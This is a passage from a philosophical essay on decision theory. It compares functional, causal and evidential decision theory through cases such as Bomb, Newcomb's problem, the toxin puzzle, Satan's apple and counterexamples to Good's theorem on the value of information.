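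dxu, a LessWrong user, defended refusal on the ground that the person receiving the demand may not be real. The scenario could be one that the blackmailer is merely imagining, and what determines whether it is real is your decision whether to pay. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. With a fallible blackmailer he has the better of this exchange. The nine refusers who got letters in the mechanical blackmail are as real as the payers, and none of them escapes the loss by refusing.

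### Whether the principle is an independent premise

CDT and EDT agents satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs. Both condition on what they have observed, and if that leaves only one possible state, the act with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest utility in that state. (An EDT agent must also give each act nonzero probability beforehand.) Guaranteed Payoffs is therefore the ex post criterion restricted to cases of certainty.

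The restriction makes the principle weaker than the ex post criterion, because someone could evaluate ex ante when she was uncertain and still obey Guaranteed Payoffs when she was certain. But the principle is enough to decide Bomb, both blackmail cases and the transparent Newcomb problem, and it agrees with the ex post criterion in all of them.

Demski says a version of FDT could accept the principle if "certainty" meant certainty in the prior. If there were no chance, even beforehand, that Left was empty, an FDT agent would take Right. MacAskill means certainty at the time of acting. This disagreement is the same as the dispute over whether to evaluate before or after the observation.

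Defending Left requires defending not updating on seeing the bomb. An agent who uses FDT's hypotheticals but does update will take Right, just as she takes both boxes when she can see into them. So it isn't quite enough to object that the principle of guaranteed payoffs takes CDT's hypotheticals for granted, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the dominance argument for two-boxing.

MacAskill considers a technical objection to the principle, that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty. But that second principle can't simply require an agent to choose the act that is best in the state she thinks nearly certain, because she may be nearly certain that her house won't burn down and still be wise to insure it. It has to give the remaining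 possibilities some weight, and if the weights are her updated probabilities, it becomes the ex post criterion.

Intuition might still support the principle independently. It sounds obvious when MacAskill states it, and Bomb makes it vivid. Commenters answered with cases in which they thought a sensible agent would break it, such as the hitchhiker who pays her driver. In another, an honest man refuses to say whether he has committed a crime even when he is innocent, because if he spoke up whenever he was innocent, his silence at other times would amount to a confession. When he is innocent, he knows that speaking would be better for him. But he probably expects people to question him again, which gives him an ex post reason for silence. If he didn't, the case for silence would be much weaker.

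Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgements about blackmail "from neutral premises". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse in which both sides stick to deeply felt intuitions. Someone who finds Guaranteed Payoffs more obvious than any argument for FDT has a reason to reject ex ante evaluation. But Demski can accept every fact about Bomb and still reject the principle without contradicting himself.

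## Regret as a test of a choice

Neither side in the dispute over Bomb could persuade the other by citing the payoffs. A critic of FDT might do better to appeal to regret. Someone who takes the box with the bomb to save $100, or who hands Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails, seems certain to wish she had chosen differently, and she can foresee this. It seems irrational to do what you already know you will regret. If that is right, the critic has an argument against FDT that doesn't start from ex post evaluation.

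### What a person may regret

Some regrets depend on information the agent lacked. Suppose a fire would be as bad for a homeowner as losing $200,000, the chance of one this year is 1%, and insurance costs $500. Going without insurance has an expected cost of $2,000, so she buys the policy. In 99 years out of 100 there is no fire, and she would have been $500 better off without the policy. She could be almost certain of this in advance, but it is no objection to buying, because when she chose she didn't know whether there would be a fire.

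A person may also wish she had been a different sort of agent. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which Twinky and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Both confess. Twinky then wishes that she and her clone were people who keep quiet, but she doesn't wish that she had kept quiet herself, since that would have added five years to her sentence. Similarly, a CDT agent who finds Newcomb's box B empty is glad that she took the $1,000 but sorry that the predictor identified her as a two-boxer.

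Only the wish to have acted otherwise, given what she knew when she acted, is a complaint about the choice itself.

The mugging would be like insurance, with the $100 as the premium and heads as the fire, if the agent had accepted the game before the toss. Nesov's agent is asked to pay only after the toss, so a closer match is an insurer who sells nothing in advance. At the end of the year he asks everyone whose house didn't burn for $500. He has already paid $200,000 to each person whose house did burn, provided he predicted that she would have handed over the $500 if it hadn't. Ex ante, being someone who pays him is worth 0.01 × $200,000 − 0.99 × $500 = $1,505. But the homeowner already knows that there was no fire when he asks for the money, so she can't excuse the payment as an ordinary policyholder can, by pointing out that she didn't know this when she paid.

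This seems to help the critic, but it also makes the charge of regret less interesting. Saying that she will regret paying because she would otherwise have been $500 richer repeats the ex post calculation, which she knew when she paid and thought irrelevant. A test based on regret adds something only if the agent fails it by her own standards.

### Arntzenius's principle

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposes a test of that kind. He takes from Piaf's song the maxim that a rational agent never decides on something knowing in advance that she will be sorry for it. He makes it precise with a principle he calls Desire Reflection. Let Des₁(X) and Des₂(X) be how desirable an agent finds X at an earlier and a later time, and let E₁ be her expectation at the earlier time. Then

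Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

The principle still allows tastes to change. Someone who likes bananas today may know that she will like oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it. Arntzenius relies only on the weaker principle that merely updating on new evidence should never produce such a conflict.

One of his reasons is that a merchant could charge an agent whose desires reverse ten cents to change her order and another ten to change it back. He concedes that she might see this coming and refuse the first trade. His other reason, which is more persuasive, is that your better-informed future self is like a friend who shares your beliefs and values but has learned something he isn't allowed to tell you. If such a friend could only advise you what to do, surely you should take his advice.

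EDT agents violate the weaker principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, Mary's opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $9 for her, and taking both has an expected value of $2. She types her choice into a computer, and before anyone acts on it she sees what the boxes contain. By then she is no longer sure what she typed. Whether the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, having chosen both boxes is now worth $1 more to her than having chosen one. So when Mary chooses, she prefers one box but knows that she will soon prefer to have taken both.

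CDT agents pass this test. Whatever the boxes contain, a CDT agent values taking both at $1 more than taking one, both before and after she looks. New evidence changes only her probabilities for the contents, and her present probabilities already equal what she expects the later ones to be. Arntzenius shows that this holds generally if she describes the possible causal situations finely enough and the evidence concerns the world before she acts. A CDT agent who refuses to pay Omega also passes. Before the toss she would have liked to be someone who pays, but she never thought that handing over the $100 would itself bring her anything.

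An updateless FDT agent also passes, more easily than any other agent. She never gives up her prior, so she scores one-boxing at $9 both before and after seeing the money. An FDT agent who did update would fail as Mary does. The principle therefore counts against EDT but not against updateless FDT, the theory that was supposed to be in trouble.

The regret test may not be sound. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, gives a lottery counterexample. A ticket costs $1 and has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Through a clerical error, someone without a ticket also wins one time in 10,000. Mary sensibly buys a ticket, later forgets whether she did, and then learns whether she won. If she won, she hopes she had no ticket, because then she has $1,000 instead of $999. If she lost, she also hopes she had no ticket, because then she saved her dollar. Schwarz concludes that it can be perfectly rational to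 do something you are certain you will later hope you didn't do.

His Mary is ranking pieces of news, and the best news would be that she won without a ticket. If she asks instead what would have happened without a ticket, she should think that she almost certainly won because she had one, so she has nothing to regret. The example therefore refutes the principle for agents who regret in the evidential way, but not for those who regret in the causal way.

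### The friend who has seen inside the box

The friend also supports a direct argument for two-boxing. In Schwarz, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, the friend has looked into the opaque box and would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. You don't need an actual friend, since you know what she would say. The general principle is that if you would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B before you know the answer.

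Schwarz finds this persuasive, and many readers will agree. For an FDT agent, though, the argument depends on how the friend evaluates the choice. A friend who evaluates ex post recommends taking both boxes, but one who reasons as an updateless FDT agent does would recommend taking only box B even after seeing that it is full, because people disposed to take such advice are the ones who find it full. Adding a friend who can see into box B turns the ordinary Newcomb problem into the transparent one, where ex ante and ex post evaluation already disagree. In the mugging, the friend has no information to add because the payer already knows how the coin landed, so advice to keep the money would be only an opinion.

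Arif Ahmed, an evidential decision theorist, rejects the principle with a counterexample. Before tomorrow's battle, you can spend your money on armour or drink, and you should obviously buy the armour. Suppose a time traveller will tell you whether you survive. Ahmed argues that the armour is a waste of money if you are going to die and unnecessary if you are going to live. You would prefer the drink whichever answer you got, yet you should buy the armour now.

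Schwarz doubts the first step. If you hear that you will die and decide to go without armour, you should think it likely that armour would have stopped the blow that kills you, so you can hardly be content with your decision. He expects readers to divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem, so Ahmed's example would persuade no one new. That seems right, because the time traveller's news concerns something your choice helps to bring about, and Newcomb's problem already raises the question of whether to treat such a thing as fixed.

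### The baseball bets

Arntzenius uses another case of this sort against the argument that EDT must be right because its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. On average, the Yankees bet gains 70 cents and the Red Sox bet loses 70 cents. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win the bet she is about to make.

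An EDT agent who hears that she will win compares $2 with $1 and bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she compares −$1 with −$2 and again bets on the Red Sox. Over 1,000 games, a consistent bettor on each team would fare as follows:

| | Told she will win | Gets each time | Told she will lose | Gets each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | 900 | $1 | 100 | −$2 | $700 |
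| Bets on the Red Sox | 100 | $2 | 900 | −$1 | −$700 |

After either announcement, the Red Sox bettor does a dollar better than the Yankees bettor who heard the same thing, but she ends up $1,400 behind overall. The same reversal occurred in the transparent Newcomb problem. An updateless FDT agent evaluates the whole policy by its prior probabilities, bets on the Yankees and wins the $700. This gives a defender of ex ante evaluation a good case against EDT, though Arntzenius wouldn't welcome the defender's support. In the same passage he calls people who leave a visible box behind insane, and says that their getting richer hardly shows that they are rational.

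Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an effect precedes its cause. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, describes how Ahmed later developed the second objection. What is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses, and an agent who has heard that she will win can foresee more money from betting on the Red Sox. On this view, we should compare bettors who heard the same announcement and ignore the totals. Schwarz replies that this just evaluates decision rules by whether they conform to EDT.

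The set-up is odd whichever way one averages. Suppose a bettor takes the Yankees when told that she will win and the Red Sox when told that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor can't tell her the truth, because either announcement makes her place the bet that falsifies it. He can be sure of telling the truth only to people who would bet the same way whatever he said. EDT agents would, so the table is still correct, but the announcement is less like ordinary evidence than it first appears.

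The CDT agent also has more regret than the table suggests. Arntzenius has him bet on the Yankees after either announcement, but assumes that he has no beliefs about which bet he will make. If he is sure that he will bet on the Yankees and hears that he will lose, he can infer that the Red Sox will win, so he regrets his choice and wants to switch. If he then becomes sure that he will switch, he can infer that the Yankees will win, so he regrets that choice too.

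### Regretting a decision as soon as it is made

Arntzenius regards this kind of instability as a defect in CDT. In his example, taken from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Killing them is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't one, and dying along with them is worth −100. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but that the chance would be 90% if he pressed the button. Under CDT, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he decides to press. Once he updates on that decision, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), and he regrets it. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath and regrets that decision instead.

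The remedy is for Johnny to decide gradually. He leans towards pressing, raises his estimate of the chance that he is a psychopath, recalculates and leans back, and repeats this until the two options look equally good. This happens when he puts that chance at one in eleven. Arntzenius admits that the resulting theory is odd, since it covers how confident Johnny should be that he will press the button and no longer whether he should press it.

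Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, agrees that the agent should reason her way to such a balance, and thinks that CDT already requires it. An agent who acts on her first estimate is like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. He disagrees about regret. In his main example, which also comes from Egan, you may shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing him −30 because he will take revenge, and holding your fire 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. At the balance point you think there is a 25% chance that you have it, and both options are worth 0. Whichever you then choose, you will at once think the other better, but Joyce holds that you may rationally choose either.

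He defends this by asking whether the regret would be warranted, that is, still appropriate if you knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. The chance of warranted regret is 25% if you shoot and 75% if you don't. A miss is three times as bad as a missed opportunity, so the expected warranted regret is the same either way.

Joyce therefore separates two principles that are easy to confuse. The strong one forbids any choice that you know you will rank below some alternative once you are better informed. The weak one forbids such a choice only if knowing about the later ranking lowers your present estimate of the choice. If an expert on hot peppers warns you that you will bitterly regret eating the one in your hand, you should put it down, because the regret you foresee is evidence about the pepper. Joyce accepts only the weak principle, so on his view foreseeable regret never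 overrides causal expected utility.

Joyce's defence doesn't help someone who pays Omega. It excuses agents whose regret may turn out to be mistaken. The payer, like the agent who reaches for the bomb, already knows the relevant facts, so her regret would certainly be warranted by causal standards. But Joyce's argument doesn't give critics of FDT anything new either. If regret matters only through its effect on causal expected utility, then telling an FDT agent that she will regret her choice just means that CDT agents choose differently.

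### Regret and dominance under each "what if"

Regretting a choice involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the theories differ over how to imagine the alternative. An EDT agent imagines learning that she had acted differently, and a CDT agent imagines changing only the act and its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the FDT agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" If someone who paid in the mugging asks that while keeping her prior probabilities for the coin, she imagines losing the chance of $10,000 on heads and doesn't wish she had refused. Schwarz has proposed the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than an alternative you can identify. An FDT agent could accept this principle and disagree only about how to interpret "would".

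The argument that two-boxing is better whatever box B contains has the same weakness. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state, so whether it dominates depends on what we count as the states. Arntzenius shows this with the baseball bets, which involve no predictor. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", neither bet dominates. If they are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is a dollar better in both, though it is plainly the worse bet.

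His diagnosis is that whether you win your bet is correlated with which bet you make. As he acknowledges, in Newcomb's problem the contents of the boxes are correlated with the choice too. He keeps them as the states anyway, and asks for uncorrelated states only in normal circumstances. A functional decision theorist can decline the exception and use states that aren't correlated with her choice:

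| | The predictor is right (99%) | The predictor is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns. If the predictor never erred, we would be left with only the left column, where the prediction is correct, and one-boxing would dominate. So whether one choice dominates depends on the decision theory, and two-boxers can't appeal to dominance without assuming their own theory. This reply works when the box is opaque. An agent who sees that the box is full needs a further argument for one-boxing, because she has to keep counting cases she can see she isn't in.

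Yudkowsky and Soares also claim as an advantage that FDT agents "have no need for ratification procedures". Ratification means checking that a decision would still look best once you had made it, so the claim implies that an FDT agent won't regret a decision the moment she reaches it. By her own standard this is true, because she keeps her prior, so neither deciding nor observing changes any option's score.

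Johnny's button shows the drawback of avoiding regret by not updating. If nobody is predicting her, no arrow runs from an FDT agent's decision function to whether she is a psychopath. She scores pressing at 8.9, presses, and still scores it at 8.9. Yet if she consulted her updated beliefs, she would think it 90% likely that she was about to die. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that the story is as confused as the smoking lesion, since pressing wouldn't distinguish psychopaths from others if everyone followed FDT. Even so, she avoids regret because she doesn't update, and an updateless CDT agent would avoid it too. Her lack of regret counts a little in her favour, since she isn't at odds with herself as Mary and Johnny are, but it can't be an independent reason for not updating.

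The cases come out as follows:

| Case | Choice | Who regrets what | Under which "what if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, no fire | Buys the policy | The homeowner regrets the $500, harmlessly | Any, once the year is over |
| Newcomb, box B empty | Takes both | The CDT agent regrets being a predictable two-boxer, but not her act | Causal |
| Newcomb, contents shown later | Takes one | The EDT agent regrets leaving the other box | Evidential, after updating |
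| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Takes one | The FDT agent regrets nothing | Functional, by the prior |
| The same | Takes one | A critic in her place would regret the $1,000 | Causal or evidential, after updating |
| Mugging, tails | Pays | The FDT agent regrets nothing | Functional, by the prior |
| The same | Pays | A critic in her place would regret the $100 | All three, after updating |
| Baseball, told she will lose | Bets on the Red Sox | The EDT agent regrets nothing, since a Yankees bet would have lost $2 | Evidential |
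| The same | Bets on the Red Sox | A critic in her place would regret missing a $1 win on the Yankees | Causal |
| Johnny's button | Decides to press | The CDT agent regrets deciding to press, and would regret deciding not to | Causal, after updating on the decision |

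## Binding oneself in advance and refusing information

A CDT agent who finds box B empty doesn't regret taking the $1,000, but she would have welcomed a chance to tie her own hands before the predictor examined her. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this wish into an argument for one-boxing when both boxes are visible:

- If warned in time, a CDT or EDT agent would bind herself to leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes.
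- If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to do that act unbound.
- It is therefore rational to leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes.

If the argument works, CDT and EDT agents have to accept the ex ante verdict on their own terms.

The claim about warned agents is true, but "in time" means something different for EDT and CDT agents. An EDT agent would bind herself any time before she looks, since learning that she had done so would be good news about box B. A CDT agent would bind herself only while doing so could still affect the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the prediction. The other forbids her to smoke and takes effect before the cancer in the smoking lesion problem spreads. She signs the first and refuses the second, so even a CDT agent treats a predictor differently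 from a lesion.

The step from binding to acting unbound is much harder to defend.

### A time lock, a drug and a toxin

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows she will face the problem and can bind herself to taking one box should do so. But he says this turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box even though it is never rational to decide to take one box.

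A shopkeeper may be wise to fit a time lock to her safe, because robbers who know about it will go elsewhere. It doesn't follow that she should refuse to open the safe if the lock fails and a robber puts a gun to her head, since she wanted the lock to make opening the safe impossible and she is now able to open it.

Derek Parfit called a more extreme case "rational irrationality". A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit regards the man's actions under its influence as irrational.

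Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, for practical purposes, only the action matters. If the robber can tell that the shopkeeper would never open the safe, she deters him as well as a lock would and saves the cost of the lock. But once he is in the shop, those savings give her a reason to refuse only if she still evaluates her act from before the robbery.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner reads your intention, and the billionaire pays in the morning, before you have to drink. He rules out contracts, side bets and other ways of binding yourself. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Ex ante, being someone who drinks is worth $990,000 and being someone who doesn't is worth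 nothing. Ex post, drinking gains you nothing and leaves you the equivalent of $10,000 worse off. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions at will, because intending to do something requires reasons to do it, and a reward for intending isn't a reason to drink.

You would gladly bind yourself to drink if the billionaire allowed it. If being willing to bind yourself made drinking rational, you would have a reason to drink and could easily form the intention. The puzzle therefore arises only for people who doubt that it is rational to do what you would have bound yourself to do. An FDT agent drinks if the scanner's reading depends on what her decision function returns for tomorrow afternoon. If the scanner reads only tonight's state of mind, someone who sincerely intended to drink and then changed her mind would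 keep the money, like the hitchhiker who wrongly expected to pay.

### Keeping to a plan

Some philosophers have argued that a plan can give an agent a reason to act. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, in which an agent adjusts her later choices to fit her plan. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts her later choices and plans around them. Suppose the hitchhiker could hire a lawyer for $500 to enforce her promise to the driver. A sophisticated chooser hires the lawyer and spends $1,500 in all, while a resolute chooser pays the driver the promised $1,000 without one. McClennen thinks an agent who can get what she wants for less by keeping to her plan has good reason to keep to it.

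David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is more selective. He holds that you should carry out a plan only if, when the time comes, you can expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. He used this test to defend keeping a promise that has brought you help, but not carrying out a threat that has failed. Suppose that in each disputed case the agent had adopted the ex ante optimal plan beforehand. Gauthier's test then gives these results:

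| Case | If she carries out the plan | If she had never adopted it | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after payment | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing | Drink |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Probably dead | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | $1,000,000 | Probably $1,000 | Take B only |
| Mugging, tails | Loses $100 | Loses nothing | Keep the $100 |
| Bomb visible in Left | Burns to death | Loses $100 | Take Right |
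| Mechanical blackmail, letter received | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000 | Pay |

The test agrees with ex ante evaluation where the plan has already benefited the agent, and with ex post evaluation where it has turned out badly. Someone who would pay the driver but thinks it mad to take the bomb may be reasoning roughly this way. But the compromise has drawbacks by ex ante standards. Omega can foresee that an agent who uses the test will keep her $100 on tails, so she gets nothing on heads. A blackmailer can also foresee that she will pay.

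Neither defence helps an agent who first hears of the boxes when she is standing in front of them, since she never adopted a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to act as she *would* have committed herself to act, so they need a stronger principle than sticking to one's plans.

### Binding oneself against the unexpected

An agent could instead bind herself now to one-box in any Newcomb problem she meets, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People committed to one-boxing in the original mostly get $1,000, while the others mostly get $1,001,000.

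If both predictors are right 99% of the time, a commitment to one-box gains an agent $979,000 on average in the original problem and costs her $980,000 in the Revenge. The commitment is therefore worth making only if she thinks the original is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. No-mega posed the same sort of problem for paying Omega.

A commenter answered that people who judge our character and reward trustworthiness are common, while demons who punish it are rare. He is probably right about the frequencies. Schwarz replied that Newcomb-like problems seem common only if we measure people's utility in money, pleasure or prison years. Real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and one another, and these concerns often give them ex post reasons to be trustworthy.

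### Satan's apple

Being unable to bind oneself can also make an agent worse off when nobody is predicting it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first piece worth 1/2 to Eve, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her.

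Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't influence whether she takes the others. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off with any given piece than without it. She therefore takes every piece, getting 1 for the apple and −10 for the expulsion, a total of −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get 0.999.

A plan she can revoke doesn't help. If she resolves to stop after a million pieces, she will still have the same reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, conclude that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Arntzenius and colleagues say that agents like Eve suffer "not for their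 irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general idea that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only describes how she would do in that other problem. We could excuse a theory for the disaster if no theory let an unbound agent avoid it, but some do.

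Meacham constructs one such theory. Let a comprehensive strategy s assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and let ic and iu be her initial probabilities and utilities. The "cohesive expected utility" of the strategy is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and ic(w : s) is the initial probability of w on the supposition, evidential or causal, that the agent follows s. She should do whatever the best strategy assigns to her present problem. This is ex ante evaluation using her initial probabilities. On the evidential version, she should one-box even when she can see into both boxes. Unlike FDT, the theory has no decision function that other people might also compute. In Satan's apple, eating any finite number of pieces is worse than eating some larger finite number, so no strategy is best, and Meacham lets Eve choose any that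 comes close enough.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities when she now has better ones. He answers that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities. That is fair, but agents who follow his theory do better only when judged by their initial probabilities.

He also mentions a problem that does not involve predictors. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere in her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Meacham's formula scores each strategy as if she were certain to follow it. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. But she should surely take into account what she would actually do there.

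### Whether a theory should endorse its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they object that CDT does not. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision-making would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for any Newcomb problem already under way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational.

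Burgess and Joyce can point out that the agent's situation has changed, since after the prediction she can no longer affect whether the predictor fills box B. Similarly, someone who would buy shares before a price rise but not after it isn't contradicting herself.

This reply is less satisfying than it looks, because the CDT agent's values haven't changed and she foresaw everything that would happen. Meacham lists circumstances in which we shouldn't expect a theory to recommend itself, such as when the agent expects to forget things, acquire new desires or lack willpower, but none of them applies here. None of them applies to an EDT agent who is about to see into both boxes either, yet she too would prefer to follow another theory.

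Self-endorsement is nevertheless a poor way to choose between ex ante and ex post evaluation, because it already favours the first. Like Soto's demand that a theory's followers never need commitments, it judges later choices from the earlier standpoint. Even an FDT agent would rewrite herself if she expected to meet a predictor who paid only people who didn't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call that problem unfair, so they require self-endorsement only in fair problems.

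### Good's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. If information is free and might bear on her decision, an agent who maximises expected utility should get it before she chooses.

In the umbrella case, the forecast is worth 7.8 to the agent because it raises her highest expected value from 70 to 77.8. In general, an informed agent can pick the best act for each observation, while an uninformed one has to pick a single act for all of them. Averaging the value of the best act for each observation always gives at least as much as the highest average value a single act can achieve.

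In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes. If each American state adopts the tax system that maximizes its residents' total income, the country's total income is at least as high as under any uniform system.

The proof assumes that looking doesn't change how likely she is to see each result, or the value of the acts open to her. Pruss (2026) explicitly assumed that the case was "non-Newcombian" when he extended the theorem to the question of whether to run an experiment.

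### Paying for a blindfold

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay not to see into the boxes. Suppose that the predictor foresees whether she will look and forecasts which boxes she will then take. If she wears a blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects only $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

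Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows where Good's reasoning goes wrong in a similar case. If the agent is sure she will refuse to look and take one box, she is 99% confident that box B is full. Good's formula uses the same 99% as the probability that she would see a full box if she looked, which makes looking worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But looking would be evidence that she takes both boxes, and so that box B is empty.

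The blindfold is worth nothing to a CDT agent or an FDT agent, because neither would choose differently while wearing it. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $11,000, while the FDT agent takes one and averages $990,000. An EDT agent who buys a cheap blindfold does far better than the CDT agent, so an aversion to information doesn't explain who ends up poor.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists never assign negative value to information. Ahmed and Salow's work suggests why this is nearly right. They defend a principle they call Conditionality, on which a rational agent makes her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so without loss. Doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as one way of doing this, so having the option can't make her worse off. An updateless agent who looks at the answer can always keep the policy she would have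 followed without looking, but an EDT agent can't, because she will reconsider once she has looked.

### Other reasons to refuse to know

Schwarz gives further counterexamples to Good's theorem. In the simplest, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and someone offers to tell you who the murderer in the novel is. You refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel.

In another case, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that you would check whether it is raining, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that you wouldn't. The other box is empty, and you may take only one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you follow CDT and don't check, you will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If you check, you will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which has an expected value of 50 cents by the probabilities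 you hold before checking. You therefore prefer not to check.

An FDT agent also refuses to look. If the predictor is accurate, not looking and taking the white box gets her $2, while looking and taking the black box gets her $1. So FDT agents sometimes avoid information, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares say. They can reply that looking isn't free here, since the predictor pays people not to look.

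In Schwarz's last counterexample, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and left the other empty. You are offered a note that names the full box and that you think is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read the note, you get $1 for certain. A CDT agent who reads it follows it, so she expects 90 cents. An updateless agent can read the note, ignore it and still get the $1, provided she still knows which box she would have taken without it.

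Schwarz describes a case in which a CDT agent does better to leave her later choice open than to bind herself to any of the available plans. A left door leads to $7, and a right door leads to two boxes, one black and one white. The same psychologist has put $10 in whichever box she would take if she went right, and nothing in the other. She has no idea which box that is, so she values the plan "go right and take the black box" at 0.5 × $10 = $5, and the same plan with the white box also at $5. Going left therefore looks like the best plan. But if she goes right without a plan, the box she takes will be the one with the $10.

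Information can mislead even when there is no predictor. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position. If it points to 52, you learn only that it is at 51, 52 or 53, and you can't tell that 52 is in the middle. Two of these numbers are odd, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is odd when it is even. When the number is odd, you become two-thirds confident that it is even. Suppose two bets are on sale for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. You would buy neither before looking, but after looking you would always buy the losing one. The case depends on the disputed view that perception can give you evidence without your knowing exactly what that evidence is.

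People may also refuse information because they don't trust themselves with it. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good assumed the agent was certain she would update correctly, and shows that an agent who isn't certain of this may be rationally required to refuse free information. A teacher who covers the names on exam papers before marking them does so for this sort of reason.

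### Is paying for ignorance irrational?

It is not irrational for a reader to avoid learning who the murderer is because she enjoys suspense, or for a teacher to cover the names on exam papers because she knows they could bias her grading. When a predictor rewards people for refusing information, agents of every kind have reason to refuse it, and the oddity lies in the environment.

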